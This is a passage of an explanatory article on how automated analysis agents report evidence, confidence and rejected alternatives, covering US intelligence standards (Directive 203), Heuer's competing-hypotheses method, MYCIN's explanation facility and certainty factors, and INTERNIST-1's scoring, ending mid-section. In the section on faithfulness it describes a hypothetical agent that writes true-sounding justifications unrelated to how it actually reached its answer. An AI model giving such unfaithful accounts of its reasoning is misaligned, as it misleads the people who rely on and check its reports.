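# How automated analysis agents explain their own conclusions: evidence, confidence and rejected alternatives

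## What a self-report contains and what analysts are required to write

An automated analysis agent is a computer program that takes in data about a situation, weighs competing explanations and settles on one. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. Early ones diagnosed diseases from symptoms and test results. Later ones have answered quiz questions, traced faults in computer systems and written intelligence assessments. Many recent ones run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text.

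A conclusion alone is of limited use to the person who has to act on it. A doctor who reads "bacterial meningitis" on a screen wants to know which findings support the diagnosis, which ones don't fit, how probable it is, and why the agent rejected other diseases that could cause the same symptoms. An agent's self-report is what it states about its own conclusion, including the evidence, its confidence and the alternatives it rejected. A self-report can contain wrong facts or a probability that is too high. Even if every line is accurate, it can still misdescribe how the agent reached its conclusion, which is harder to notice.

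Human analysts also have to account for their conclusions. The US intelligence agencies have put their requirements for this in writing, and those requirements are a convenient standard for judging a program.

### A factory stops shipping

Suppose a company buys valves from a factory abroad, and no lorry has left the factory for nine days. The company's analyst considers three explanations, or hypotheses: a machine has broken down, the workers are on strike, or the factory has run out of cash. She has daily photographs of the site and has telephoned two of the factory's suppliers. A good report from her might read like this:

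> A machine breakdown at the factory is likely (about 65%). A repair contractor's vans have stood outside since the second day, the staff car park is full on weekdays, and steel still arrives. However, the factory has told its customers nothing, although firms usually announce a breakdown, and a breakdown does not explain why the factory was late paying both suppliers last month. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has seen inside the factory and the photographs show only the gate and the car park. We assume that the factory pays for its steel on delivery. If it paid months ago, the deliveries are not evidence of whether it has cash now. A cash shortage is unlikely (about 25%), because suppliers stop delivering to a customer who cannot pay, and such a customer seldom hires contractors. A strike is very unlikely (about 10%), because strikers do not fill the car park. If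 the steel stops arriving, we will think a cash shortage more likely.

The analyst's opening sentence gives the conclusion and its likelihood, meaning the stated probability that the judgment is true. She then gives the supporting evidence, followed by the contrary evidence, which consists of an expected sign that is missing (the announcement) and an observed fact that the favoured hypothesis doesn't explain (the late payments). The sentence about low confidence states her analytic confidence, which is her rating of how sound the basis of the judgment is, rather than a second probability. She then states an assumption, the two rejected alternatives with the reason for rejecting each, and an event that would change her mind.

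### What Directive 203 asks for

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, applies to every analytic product those agencies write. Most parts of the factory report have a counterpart in the directive.

Likelihood gets the strictest treatment. Analysts who express a probability in words must take the words from one of two parallel sets, and each word stands for a range:

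| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to keep to one set of probability terms, and a product that mixes sets must carry a disclaimer. The scale has no term for 0% or 100%. Its bands vary in width, with "likely" covering 25 percentage points and "roughly even chance" only ten. An event with a 40% chance counts as "unlikely", which may surprise readers who take that word to mean the event can be dismissed.

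Another standard requires analysts to distinguish underlying information, assumptions and judgments. Underlying information is what the sources supplied ("steel still arrives"). An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports the argument ("the factory pays on delivery"). A judgment is a conclusion drawn from both ("a machine has broken down"). Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and they should explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. They should also describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is, what access and motives a source has, and whether someone may be trying to deceive them.

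ODNI wants analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when the uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have grave results. Analysts should discuss, for example, the assumptions behind each alternative, its likelihood and its implications for US interests. The requirement to acknowledge significant contrary information appears under a separate heading, on clear and logical argument. ODNI asks in three places for indicators, the future observations that would change the analyst's mind. Analysts should name what would alter the uncertainty, what would alter the judgment, and what would make an alternative more or less likely. When a judgment differs from one already published, they should explain what new information or different reasoning led to the change. They should not avoid a hard judgment to lower the risk of being wrong.

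Much of this is less strict than it sounds. The standards use "must" for the probability terms and the rule about confidence levels described below, and they also require analysts to "consider" contrary information and other perspectives. But the passages on what to write about alternatives, assumptions and indicators mostly use "should" or "as appropriate", and the standards as a whole apply in a way that suits the product's purpose, sources and deadline. A two-paragraph overnight note that omits the alternatives does not automatically break the rules. It would be unfair to fail a program for an omission that analysts are also allowed to make.

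The 2015 standards still apply. ODNI has since made technical amendments to Directive 203, but the changes it describes are administrative, such as annual training for analysts and more independence for the ombuds, the official who hears complaints about biased or politicized analysis. The directive is still on ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, but ODNI states above the list that all the community's policies are under review "for compliance with Executive direction", so the directive could be revised.

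### Likelihood and analytic confidence

The remaining "must" forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. Likelihood refers to the event, and analytic confidence to the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst might write, "We have high confidence that the factory is likely to reopen in May." A hurried reader sees "high" and thinks of something like 90%, when the writer meant that good sources support a chance of perhaps 60%.

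Two estimates can give the same probability with different levels of confidence. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst who knows nothing about the two candidates in a foreign election may also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, and a single opinion poll could move her estimate for one of them to 80%.

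The agencies have had great trouble using this distinction, though it is sound enough in principle. The evidence is in a paper from the National Intelligence University, the intelligence community's own college, which ODNI (2024) released in response to a freedom-of-information request. The paper draws on information up to April 2019. According to the paper, the trouble began before the directive existed. An October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs, the flawed analysis that preceded the Iraq War, used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required evaluators to check whether intelligence products properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis, but it did not define the levels.

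Most agencies then settled on high, moderate and low levels of confidence but disagreed about what earned each. All of them looked chiefly at the quality of the sources. Some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception, so the same body of evidence could be rated "moderate" at one agency and "low" at another. Senior readers complained that they could not follow the ratings. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the writers of the President's daily briefing and of the community's joint estimates to put probability and confidence in separate statements, and the 2015 directive adopted the idea. According to the university's paper, the confusion continued, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". The directive lists what confidence "may be based on", such as the logic, the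 quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but does not specify what separates high from moderate.

Better definitions might not be enough, because the same things affect both ratings. Thin or doubtful sources lower analytic confidence, and they should also make the analyst less sure of the event. The paper illustrates this with two reports about imaginary countries. In one, Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and the analysts have moderate confidence in that judgment, which is plausible. In the other, Sylvania will almost certainly invade, and the analysts have low confidence. ODNI's released text calls this second report nonsensical. In the table of terms, "almost certainly" means at least 95%. An analyst needs strong grounds for a figure that high, and by reporting low confidence she admits that she has none. She should not estimate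 95% today if a single phone call tomorrow could lower the figure to 60%.

Both versions keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. The ban on combining them in one sentence prevents confusing wording, but it doesn't stop an analyst from confusing the two concepts.

The university's authors offered four options: write better guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it with something else, or do nothing. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency had experimented with keeping the two ratings separate, using a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It later dropped the scheme.

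Computer scientists use the word "confidence" differently from analysts. When a program prints "confidence: 0.83" beside an answer, the number usually means the probability that the answer is right, which analysts would call a likelihood. (Some programs print a fit score, which measures how closely the data match what a hypothesis predicts and is not a probability.) Two agents could look at the silent factory and both print 0.65 for a breakdown, one after seeing three photographs and the other after reading a month of maintenance records. An analyst would have to report low confidence for the first and higher confidence for the second. A program that gives only the number leaves out half of what Directive 203 asks for on uncertainty.

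### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Directive 203 prescribes what an analyst's report should contain but not how the analyst should reach its conclusions. The best-known procedure for comparing alternatives is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised for a set of particularly difficult intelligence problems. Heuer (1999) devotes a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* to the method.

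Heuer worried that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the information supports it, and stop when it does, which is usually the case. They overlook that most of the same information would support other answers equally well. In his example, a fever is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is. Heuer says evidence has diagnostic value when it helps distinguish between hypotheses, and his method is largely a way of finding such evidence.

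The work starts with a list of hypotheses, preferably from a group of people with different views, since individuals are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Heuer says analysts should reject only disproved hypotheses at this stage, meaning those with positive evidence against them, and keep unproven ones, for which no evidence has turned up. In his example, the intelligence community reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons before it did so in 1998. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see no indication. Similarly, a factory that has run out of cash has every reason to hide it, so a lack of evidence would be a weak reason to reject the hypothesis of a cash shortage.

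Next the analyst lists the evidence and arguments, with her own assumptions among them and also the things that ought to have happened and have not. She then draws up a matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and fills it in row by row. For each item she asks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis (+), inconsistent with it (−, or −− for a strong conflict) or irrelevant to it (0). For the factory the result might be:

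| Evidence | Breakdown | Strike | Cash shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lorry has left for nine days | + | + | + |
| The staff car park is full on weekdays | + | −− | + |
| Repair vans have stood outside since day two | + | 0 | − |
| Steel still arrives | + | − | −− |
| Two suppliers received their money late last month | 0 | 0 | + |
| The factory has told its customers nothing | − | − | + |

In the fourth step, the analyst rewords, adds or merges hypotheses where needed and removes evidence that has no diagnostic value. Here she removes the top row, because every hypothesis explains the missing lorries that prompted the inquiry. Heuer advises keeping such items in a separate list as a record of what the analyst considered.

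She then reads down the columns and tries to eliminate hypotheses. As a rule of thumb, the hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. Breakdown has one, cash shortage three and strike four. The pluses don't separate breakdown from cash shortage, because each has three once the top row is removed. Heuer considers pluses far less significant than minuses, since anyone can list many facts that agree with a reasonable hypothesis, but a fact that clearly conflicts with one is hard to find.

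Heuer also calls the ranking rough. For example, the row about late payments has no minus, so it doesn't affect a count of minuses, even though the late payments matter. He mentions a finer version in which the analyst writes in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a factory with a broken machine and healthy finances has a 10% chance of having paid late last month, and a factory short of cash has an 80% chance. The late payments are then eight times as probable under a cash shortage. An analyst who had thought a breakdown ten times as likely as a cash shortage should, after learning of the payments, think it only 1.25 times as likely (10/8), a large shift that the plus and the zero in the matrix don't show.

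In the sixth step, the analyst looks for the few items of evidence that the conclusion depends on and asks what would follow if they were wrong. In the factory example, that item is the steel. If the factory paid for it months ago, the double minus against a cash shortage disappears, and that hypothesis has one minus, the same as the breakdown hypothesis. This is why her report gives the assumption about payment on delivery its own paragraph.

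In the last two steps, the analyst reports the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses and identifies future events that would show things taking a different course than expected. Heuer goes further than ODNI's Directive 203, which asks for an assessment of the alternatives but does not explicitly ask for the reasons against them. He argues that if analysis proceeds by elimination, a written case for a judgment is incomplete unless it also discusses the alternatives and why the analyst rejected them. Heuer admitted that analysts had seldom supplied such reasons. Explaining the rejections makes a report longer, many analysts feel that it weakens the case for the chosen answer, and a reader might come to favor one of the rejected ideas.

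Dhami et al. (2019) describe ACH as an attempt to protect analysts from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They report that critics have found several shortcomings in it. Researchers have also tested whether it makes judgments more accurate. In Dhami et al.'s summary, the analyst chooses a hypothesis based solely on the evidence inconsistent with each one. Heuer's own text is less mechanical. He writes that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide the answer. In his view, an analyst who disagrees with what the matrix shows has left out something that influences her thinking and should add it.

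That advice is reasonable, but it makes the matrix a less reliable record of how the analyst arrived at her judgment. Heuer recommends the finished matrix as an audit trail, but if an analyst may add rows until it agrees with her, someone who sees only the table can't tell whether she drew her conclusion from the evidence or looked for evidence to support it.

### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and results. If a well-calibrated agent gives 65% to each of 100 conclusions, about 65 of them will be right. Calibration can only be judged over many statements, so the term does not apply to the single report on the factory. If the cause turns out to be a strike, that alone does not show that 65% was the wrong figure for a breakdown. The verbal bands make checking less precise, since any success rate from 55% to 80% is consistent with "likely".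 Researchers have several measures for the gap between stated and actual rates, and all of them need many cases with known answers.

An agent can be well calibrated without examining any evidence. Suppose that 65% of factory stoppages come from broken machines. An agent that answers "breakdown, 65%" every time will be perfectly calibrated over the long run.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what produced the conclusion. Suppose the same lazy agent has a component that writes reports. The component receives the conclusion and the file on the factory, selects facts that support the conclusion, and writes a paragraph about the repair vans, the full car park and the steel. Every fact in the paragraph is true, the argument is as good as the analyst's, and the 65% is calibrated. But the vans had no effect on the conclusion. The agent would have given the same answer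 and the same figure if the photographs had shown a picket line.

Such a report will mislead a reader when the evidence changes. If she learns that the vans belong to the firm next door, she will assume that the case for a breakdown is weaker and ask the agent for a new figure, which will still be 65%. The promised indicator is useless too, because the agent's answer would not change if the steel deliveries stopped. The report could still pass a check against Directive 203, because an evaluator can tell from the product whether it contains contrary information, assumptions and alternatives, but not whether any of them influenced the judgment.

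An honest human analyst can also write an unfaithful report without knowing it. The opening chapter of Heuer's book, published by the CIA (1999), recalls a basic finding of psychology, that people have no conscious experience of most of what happens in their minds. Heuer saw that analysts who worked through ACH often realized that their judgments rested on very few factors, not on the large mass of information they had thought was influencing them. Directive 203 provides no way to check whether an analyst's report is faithful.

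An experimenter can test a program's explanation by deleting the repair vans from the file, running the agent again and seeing whether the figure changes. The same test doesn't work on a human analyst who has already read the file, because they would remember the vans. A programmer can also have the agent keep a trace, a record of its steps written as it works. If those steps are the ones that produced the conclusion, an explanation based on the trace has a stronger claim to be faithful than any paragraph written afterwards.

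## How MYCIN answered why, how and why not

MYCIN kept such a trace. Researchers at Stanford University wrote the program in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers, which reproduce enough of the program's output for a reader to check its explanations.

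MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on. The team then realised that the same display, translated into English, would give a doctor part of the reason for the program's question.

### One rule and how the program reached it

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 009, one of the short ones, applies when an organism is gram-negative (one of two groups into which bacteria are sorted using a laboratory dye called the Gram stain) and a coccus, meaning round. The program then concludes with a certainty of .8 that the organism is *Neisseria*, the genus that includes the cause of meningococcal meningitis.

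*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) gives the rule both in the programming language LISP and in English. The program assembles the English version from the parts of the rule, using a stock translation for each of about 60 building blocks. If an expert changes the rule, the wording of the explanation changes with it.

A consultation works backwards from a goal. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes the top rule, which is roughly that if an organism needs treatment, the program should list the drugs that might work and pick the best. To test that condition, the program looks up the rules that determine whether an organism needs treatment, then the rules that determine whether those rules' conditions hold, and so on. Along the way it needs the organism's identity, so it retrieves every rule that can conclude something about identity, including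 Rule 009. That rule needs the Gram stain, a laboratory result, so the program asks the doctor for it. If the answer is "gram-negative", the program goes on to the organism's shape, and if it is "gram-positive", the program drops the rule.

Unless the doctor already knows the organism's identity for certain, MYCIN tries all the rules about identity and keeps every candidate they support. It therefore avoids stopping at the first answer that fits, a habit that worried Heuer, but it can only consider organisms that someone has written a rule for.

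### The history tree

As it runs, MYCIN builds what its designers called a history tree. Each node represents a goal and lists the question the program asked, the rules it tried, and whether each rule succeeded or which clause made it fail. When a rule needs another fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal on the branch below.

In the published example, the top goal was to identify an organism called ORGANISM-1. Rule 009 failed and Rule 003 succeeded. Rule 003 required the organism's category, roughly its family. Rule 037 could supply the category, but that rule depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, so MYCIN asked this as question 15.

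A doctor who types WHY at question 15 moves one level up the tree. The program prints the goal of finding the organism's category, the three conditions of Rule 037 that already hold, and what the rule will conclude if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. A second WHY moves up again, to Rule 003 and the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree. If the doctor asks how the program established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027 and a certainty of .8. If the doctor asks about the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. MYCIN thus separates what the doctor supplied from what it inferred, as analysts are supposed to do under Directive 203.

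The example's printed tree wrongly shows Rule 009 failing at clause 1, the Gram stain. In the accompanying dialogue, which uses the same question numbers, the organism is gram-negative, so clause 1 holds. The organism is also a rod, so the rule should have failed at clause 2. The error was probably made in drawing the figure, not by the program. A reader can catch it because the tree shows which clause failed as well as which rule.

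A question such as "Why did you rule out streptococcus?" is harder to answer, because the program has to explain something that did not happen. It first classifies the question by matching words against a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and some 50 sentence patterns. A routine then finds every rule that could have concluded "streptococcus" and looks up what stopped each one. In Scott and colleagues' example, the only such rule is Rule 033, whose second clause requires a coccus. The program had already found that clause to be false, so it never tried the rule. If the doctor asks why the organism can't be a coccus, the program replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

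This reason is specific and traces back to a laboratory finding, and by Heuer's account analysts seldom supplied as much. However, the routine checks for missing support, which is not always the same as contrary evidence. A rule also has no effect when the doctor answers "unknown" to one of its questions. Streptococcus would then lack support just as it does here, although nothing would count against it. Heuer would call streptococcus disproved when the organism is known to be rod-shaped, but only unproven when the answer is "unknown". The doctor has to ask which clause failed to tell the two cases apart.

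The program can also search the tree for uses of a particular finding. When a doctor asks how it used the organism's need for oxygen, it lists three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but failed for some other reason. This is like reading along a row of the ACH matrix, whereas answering the streptococcus question is like reading down a column.

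There is good reason to think these answers are faithful, since the rules in the tree are the ones that produced the conclusion. A doctor can also run a version of the repair-van test by typing CHANGE and a question number, giving a different answer, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. Language models need much more elaborate testing, because their stated reasons may have played no part in producing their answers. But MYCIN could explain only what was in its rules. The team first wrote the procedure for choosing drugs as ordinary LISP code, and Clancey later worked on turning it into rules so that the program could explain that part too.

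### Certainty factors

MYCIN gave every conclusion a certainty factor from −1 (disproved) to +1 (definite). Zero meant either no evidence or evidence that balanced out. When MYCIN printed a rule, it described a factor of .8 or more as "strongly suggestive evidence", .4 to .8 as "suggestive" and anything lower as "weakly suggestive". If the best-supported value of an attribute had a factor of .2 or less, it treated the attribute as unknown.

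An expert gives each rule a factor, which applies in full only if all the rule's conditions are certain. Otherwise the program multiplies the factor by the certainty of the least certain condition. For example, if a rule has a factor of .8 and three conditions with certainties of 1, .8 and .6, the rule contributes .6 × .8 = .48.

When two rules bear on the same hypothesis, with contributions X and Y, the program combines them like this:

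| Evidence | Combined factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both support | X + Y(1 − X) | .5 and .9 give .95 |
| Both oppose | X + Y(1 + X) | −.5 and −.4 give −.7 |
| One supports, one opposes | (X + Y) / (1 − m), where m is the smaller of the two, ignoring signs | .55 and −.5 give .1 |

The formula for mixed evidence dates from about 1977. Before that, the program added up the support and the opposition separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, explains that eight or nine good supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to .999, but a single opposing rule at .8 would then cut it to .199, just below the threshold. The new formula gives about .99 for the same evidence.

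The published explanation for *E. coli* lists the program's reasons in order. The doctor had entered *E. coli* with a certainty of .3, and three rules then raised it in turn to .47, .55 and .74. The program prints only these running totals, but the first formula gives each rule's own contribution. If a rule raises the total from X to Z, its contribution is Y = (Z − X) / (1 − X).

| Source | Running total | Calculation | Contribution |
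|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's answer to question 9 | .30 | | .30 |
| Rule 021 | .47 | .17 / .70 | .24 |
| Rule 084 | .55 | .08 / .53 | .15 |
| Rule 003 | .74 | .19 / .45 | .42 |

So each contribution is the share of the remaining doubt that the rule removes. Doubt starts at .70 after the doctor's answer and falls to .53, .45 and finally .26. The order of the rules doesn't affect the final total, but it does affect the size of each step. If Rule 003 had come right after the doctor's answer, it would have raised the total by .30 instead of .19. Rule 003 contributed .42 and experts gave it a factor of .9, so its weakest condition must have had a certainty of only about .47 (.42/.9). That condition would be a good place for a doctor to start challenging the conclusion, but the running totals don't show its certainty.

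The program also lists the other candidates after *E. coli* (.74): bacteroides at .7, klebsiella at .4, pseudomonas at .22, enterobacter at .21, a species of proteus at .19, and serratia and salmonella at .03 or less. MYCIN normally cut the list at the largest gap, here between .7 and .4, and looked for drugs to cover everything above the cut, so it did not have to choose between *E. coli* and bacteroides. A doctor who asked about bacteroides would learn that Rule 095 had supported it.

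In the explanation for *E. coli*, the column for evidence against the hypothesis is empty. This column was probably often empty, because few of MYCIN's rules had negative factors. The designers suspected that experts naturally state evidence positively. Unlike INTERNIST-1, another medical program of the period, MYCIN did not score patients against a full profile of each disease, so contrary evidence mostly counted only if an expert had thought to write a rule for it.

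### What .74 means

The .74 for *E. coli* is not a 74% probability, because the eight factors add up to 2.51 and an organism can have only one identity. (Shortliffe wrote that factors for mutually exclusive values could not total more than 1, but in the published output they do.) The designers knew that users might confuse the factors with probabilities. Partly to discourage this, they had doctors enter their own certainty as a whole number up to 10.

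MYCIN's certainty factor measures a change in belief, so a less probable hypothesis can rank above a more probable one, as Adams showed in 1976 in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. If the evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90%, doubt falls from 20% to 10%. The evidence has removed half the doubt, so the factor is .5. If it raises another from 20% to 80%, it removes three quarters of the doubt, and the factor is .75. Adams's two hypotheses can't be mutually exclusive, because their final probabilities add up to more than 100%, but the same problem can occur with rival organisms. If one rises from 50% to 55% and another from 10% to 40%, their factors are .1 and .33.

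Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* translates certainty factors exactly into probabilistic terms. Let λ be the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive certainty factor is then (λ − 1)/λ, and a negative one is λ − 1. The logarithm of λ is the weight of evidence. With these definitions, the three combining formulas follow exactly from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and combining two factors is the same as adding their weights.

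For *E. coli*, a factor of .74 makes λ about 3.8. That would raise a 10% chance before the evidence to about 30%, or a 50% chance to about 79%. MYCIN's report doesn't include the starting probability, so a doctor can't work out the new one from it. Nobody can check the factors for calibration in the usual way either, because a factor of .74 doesn't predict how often such conclusions will prove right.

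The translation also shows that adding weights is correct only if the items of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that the Chernobyl disaster killed thousands. If all three come from one source, they are worth little more than one report, but the formula counts each in full. Heckerman argues that the independence assumption is almost impossible to satisfy when there are more than two possible answers. Adams found that experts also could not choose their numbers freely. If a disease has a prior probability of 1 in 11 and one finding has a factor of .7, a factor above about .04 for a second independent finding would push the probability past 100%.

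A system built on such rules also can't lower its confidence in one explanation when an alternative accounts for the same facts, unless someone writes a rule for every combination of findings. In Heckerman's example, a man hears from his neighbours that his burglar alarm is ringing, and then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set it off. He should now think a burglary less likely. But a rule that takes the alarm as evidence of burglary makes the system more confident of a burglary, because the earthquake makes it more certain that the alarm rang and the rule passes that certainty on.

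MYCIN's designers accepted much of this. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports that they had noticed many of the same limits by January 1976. They replied that when many organisms are possible, each starts with a small probability, so a certainty factor is close to the probability itself. They also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two or more. Most importantly, the program worked, and Adams thought it escaped the difficulties because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple.

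William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested the last defence in 1979 by rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale and rerunning ten meningitis cases. Rounding to 0, .333, .666 or 1 (or their negatives) changed the list of organisms in five cases and the treatment in one. Rounding to 0, .5 or 1 changed nine lists but only three treatments. This is good evidence that the treatments did not depend on exact factors, but much weaker support for the explanations. A single drug often covers many organisms, so the treatment could stay the same while the list of suspects changed. The designers conceded that they would have had reason to doubt the model if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis. A doctor should therefore not treat the gap between *E. coli* at .74 and bacteroides at .7 as meaningful.

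Another weakness of the number is that it can mix likelihood with analytic confidence, which Directive 203 keeps separate. According to the designers, a rule's factor could reflect how far the evidence raised the probability, how sure the expert was of the rule, and how dangerous it would be to miss the organism. They gave pseudomonas extra weight in burned patients because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. An explanation that prints ".2" doesn't show whether the expert meant a fairly precise increase of 20% or was only 20% certain of the connection.

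Shortliffe himself later co-wrote a critique of the certainty-factor model with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. They described the model's theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks, which are diagrams of how facts depend on one another, with probabilities attached.

### The blinded evaluation

The claim that MYCIN worked rests partly on a careful trial. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had selected from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the patients had actually received served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

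Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. They rated each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 57.5% for the actual treatment and 30% for the student. MYCIN and three of the five Stanford specialists never failed to cover a treatable organism. The research fellow, the resident and the other two specialists each failed once, and the student failed three times.

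Yu had worked on MYCIN's meningitis rules, but the blinding and the independent choice of cases protect the result fairly well from bias. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, a small margin over the best human's 50. The authors found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. They also acknowledged that ten cases are few.

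The raters judged only the treatments and saw no rules, certainty factors or answers to WHY. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether the explanations were accurate or helped anyone spot a mistake, even though 200 physicians in a later survey rated good explanations the most important requirement for such a program.

### Clancey's objection

Clancey found a different fault when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. His complaint in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is that the trace stops at the rule, not that it misreports what the program did. For example, one of MYCIN's rules bars tetracycline for patients under eight. If asked why it rejected the drug for a six-year-old, the program could cite the rule and the child's age, but not the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline binds to growing bones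 and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had put that reason in the program, because it could apply the rule correctly without it.

MYCIN's explanations also leave out the reason for the order of its questions. The program tries rules in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. It therefore considers alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543). A student may mistake this for medical strategy, but the order comes only from the rule numbers.

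Even within a rule, a student can't tell what each condition is for. One rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child drinks, not because age is evidence of the infection. WHY would list both conditions in the same way. The explanation is faithful, in that both conditions controlled whether the rule applied, but a reader could easily draw the wrong medical lesson from it.

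Clancey proposed adding three kinds of knowledge to the rules. Strategy would give the plan behind the order of work, such as considering whether something has weakened the patient's defences. Structure would group findings and diseases into families that a strategy could refer to. Support would give the reason a rule is true. He also wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. The program's explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one type of bacterium was that alcoholics may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carries organisms to the lungs, and that they have less resistance to infection.

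Explanations like this would be far more useful to a student. But MYCIN reached its conclusion without using any fact about inhaled secretions, so the added text can justify the rule but doesn't show how the program reasoned, as the trace does. The text could also be wrong without affecting any diagnosis. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the sugar. Research has discredited that account, but it remains a good way to remember a sound rule. Physicians had much the same limitation as MYCIN, and very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed when Clancey asked them to.

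## How INTERNIST-1 scored diagnoses by their fit to disease profiles

Unlike MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 needed no special rule to lower a diagnosis's score for a missing symptom or a fact that didn't fit. Jack Myers, a physician, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, developed the program at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, and Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. They aimed to cover all of internal medicine, where a patient may have several diseases at once. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) gives the scoring rules in enough detail to work out a score by hand.

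### The disease profile

The program's knowledge consisted mainly of more than 500 disease profiles. Each profile lists the findings doctors have reported in patients with the disease, including symptoms, physical signs, laboratory results and facts such as age. The profile for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, has 75 findings.

Each finding in a profile has two numbers. Evoking strength is how strongly a doctor who sees the finding should suspect this disease. Frequency is how often patients with the disease have the finding. A third number, import, belongs to the finding itself and is the same for every disease. It reflects how much the finding needs an explanation in any patient who has it. The program converts the numbers into points:

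| Number | Evoking strength (points if the patient has the finding) | Frequency (points if the patient lacks it) | Import (points if the disease doesn't explain it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to suggest any disease (+1) | | |
| 1 | The disease is a rare cause of it (+4) | Rare in the disease (−1) | Usually unimportant (−2) |
| 2 | The disease causes a sizeable minority of instances (+10) | In a sizeable minority of cases (−4) | Sometimes matters (−6) |
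| 3 | The disease is the commonest cause (+20) | In about half of cases (−7) | Of medium importance (−10) |
| 4 | The disease is by far the commonest cause (+40) | In most cases (−15) | Doctors can rarely ignore it (−20) |
| 5 | Only this disease causes it (+80) | In nearly all cases (−30) | Some diagnosis must explain it (−40) |

The team chose the numbers by judgment, after reading the literature and consulting clinicians, because the literature seldom supplied real quantities.

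Evoking strength and frequency can differ greatly for the same finding. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. If a patient has a fever, the disease's score rises by one point, since so many other illnesses cause fever. If the patient has no fever, the score falls by 15, since most people with the disease have one.

### Four lists and a worked case

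For every disease that could explain at least one of the patient's findings, INTERNIST-1 keeps four lists:

- findings that the patient has and the disease explains
- findings that the disease often or sometimes produces but the patient lacks
- findings that the patient has but the disease doesn't explain
- findings on the profile that nobody has checked yet

INTERNIST-1 adds points to a diagnosis for each of the patient's findings that the disease explains. It subtracts points for findings that the disease predicts but the patient lacks, and for findings that the patient has but the disease doesn't explain. These are the same two kinds of contrary evidence as in the factory analyst's report. Unlike findings known to be absent, unchecked findings don't affect the score, but the program uses them to choose its next questions.

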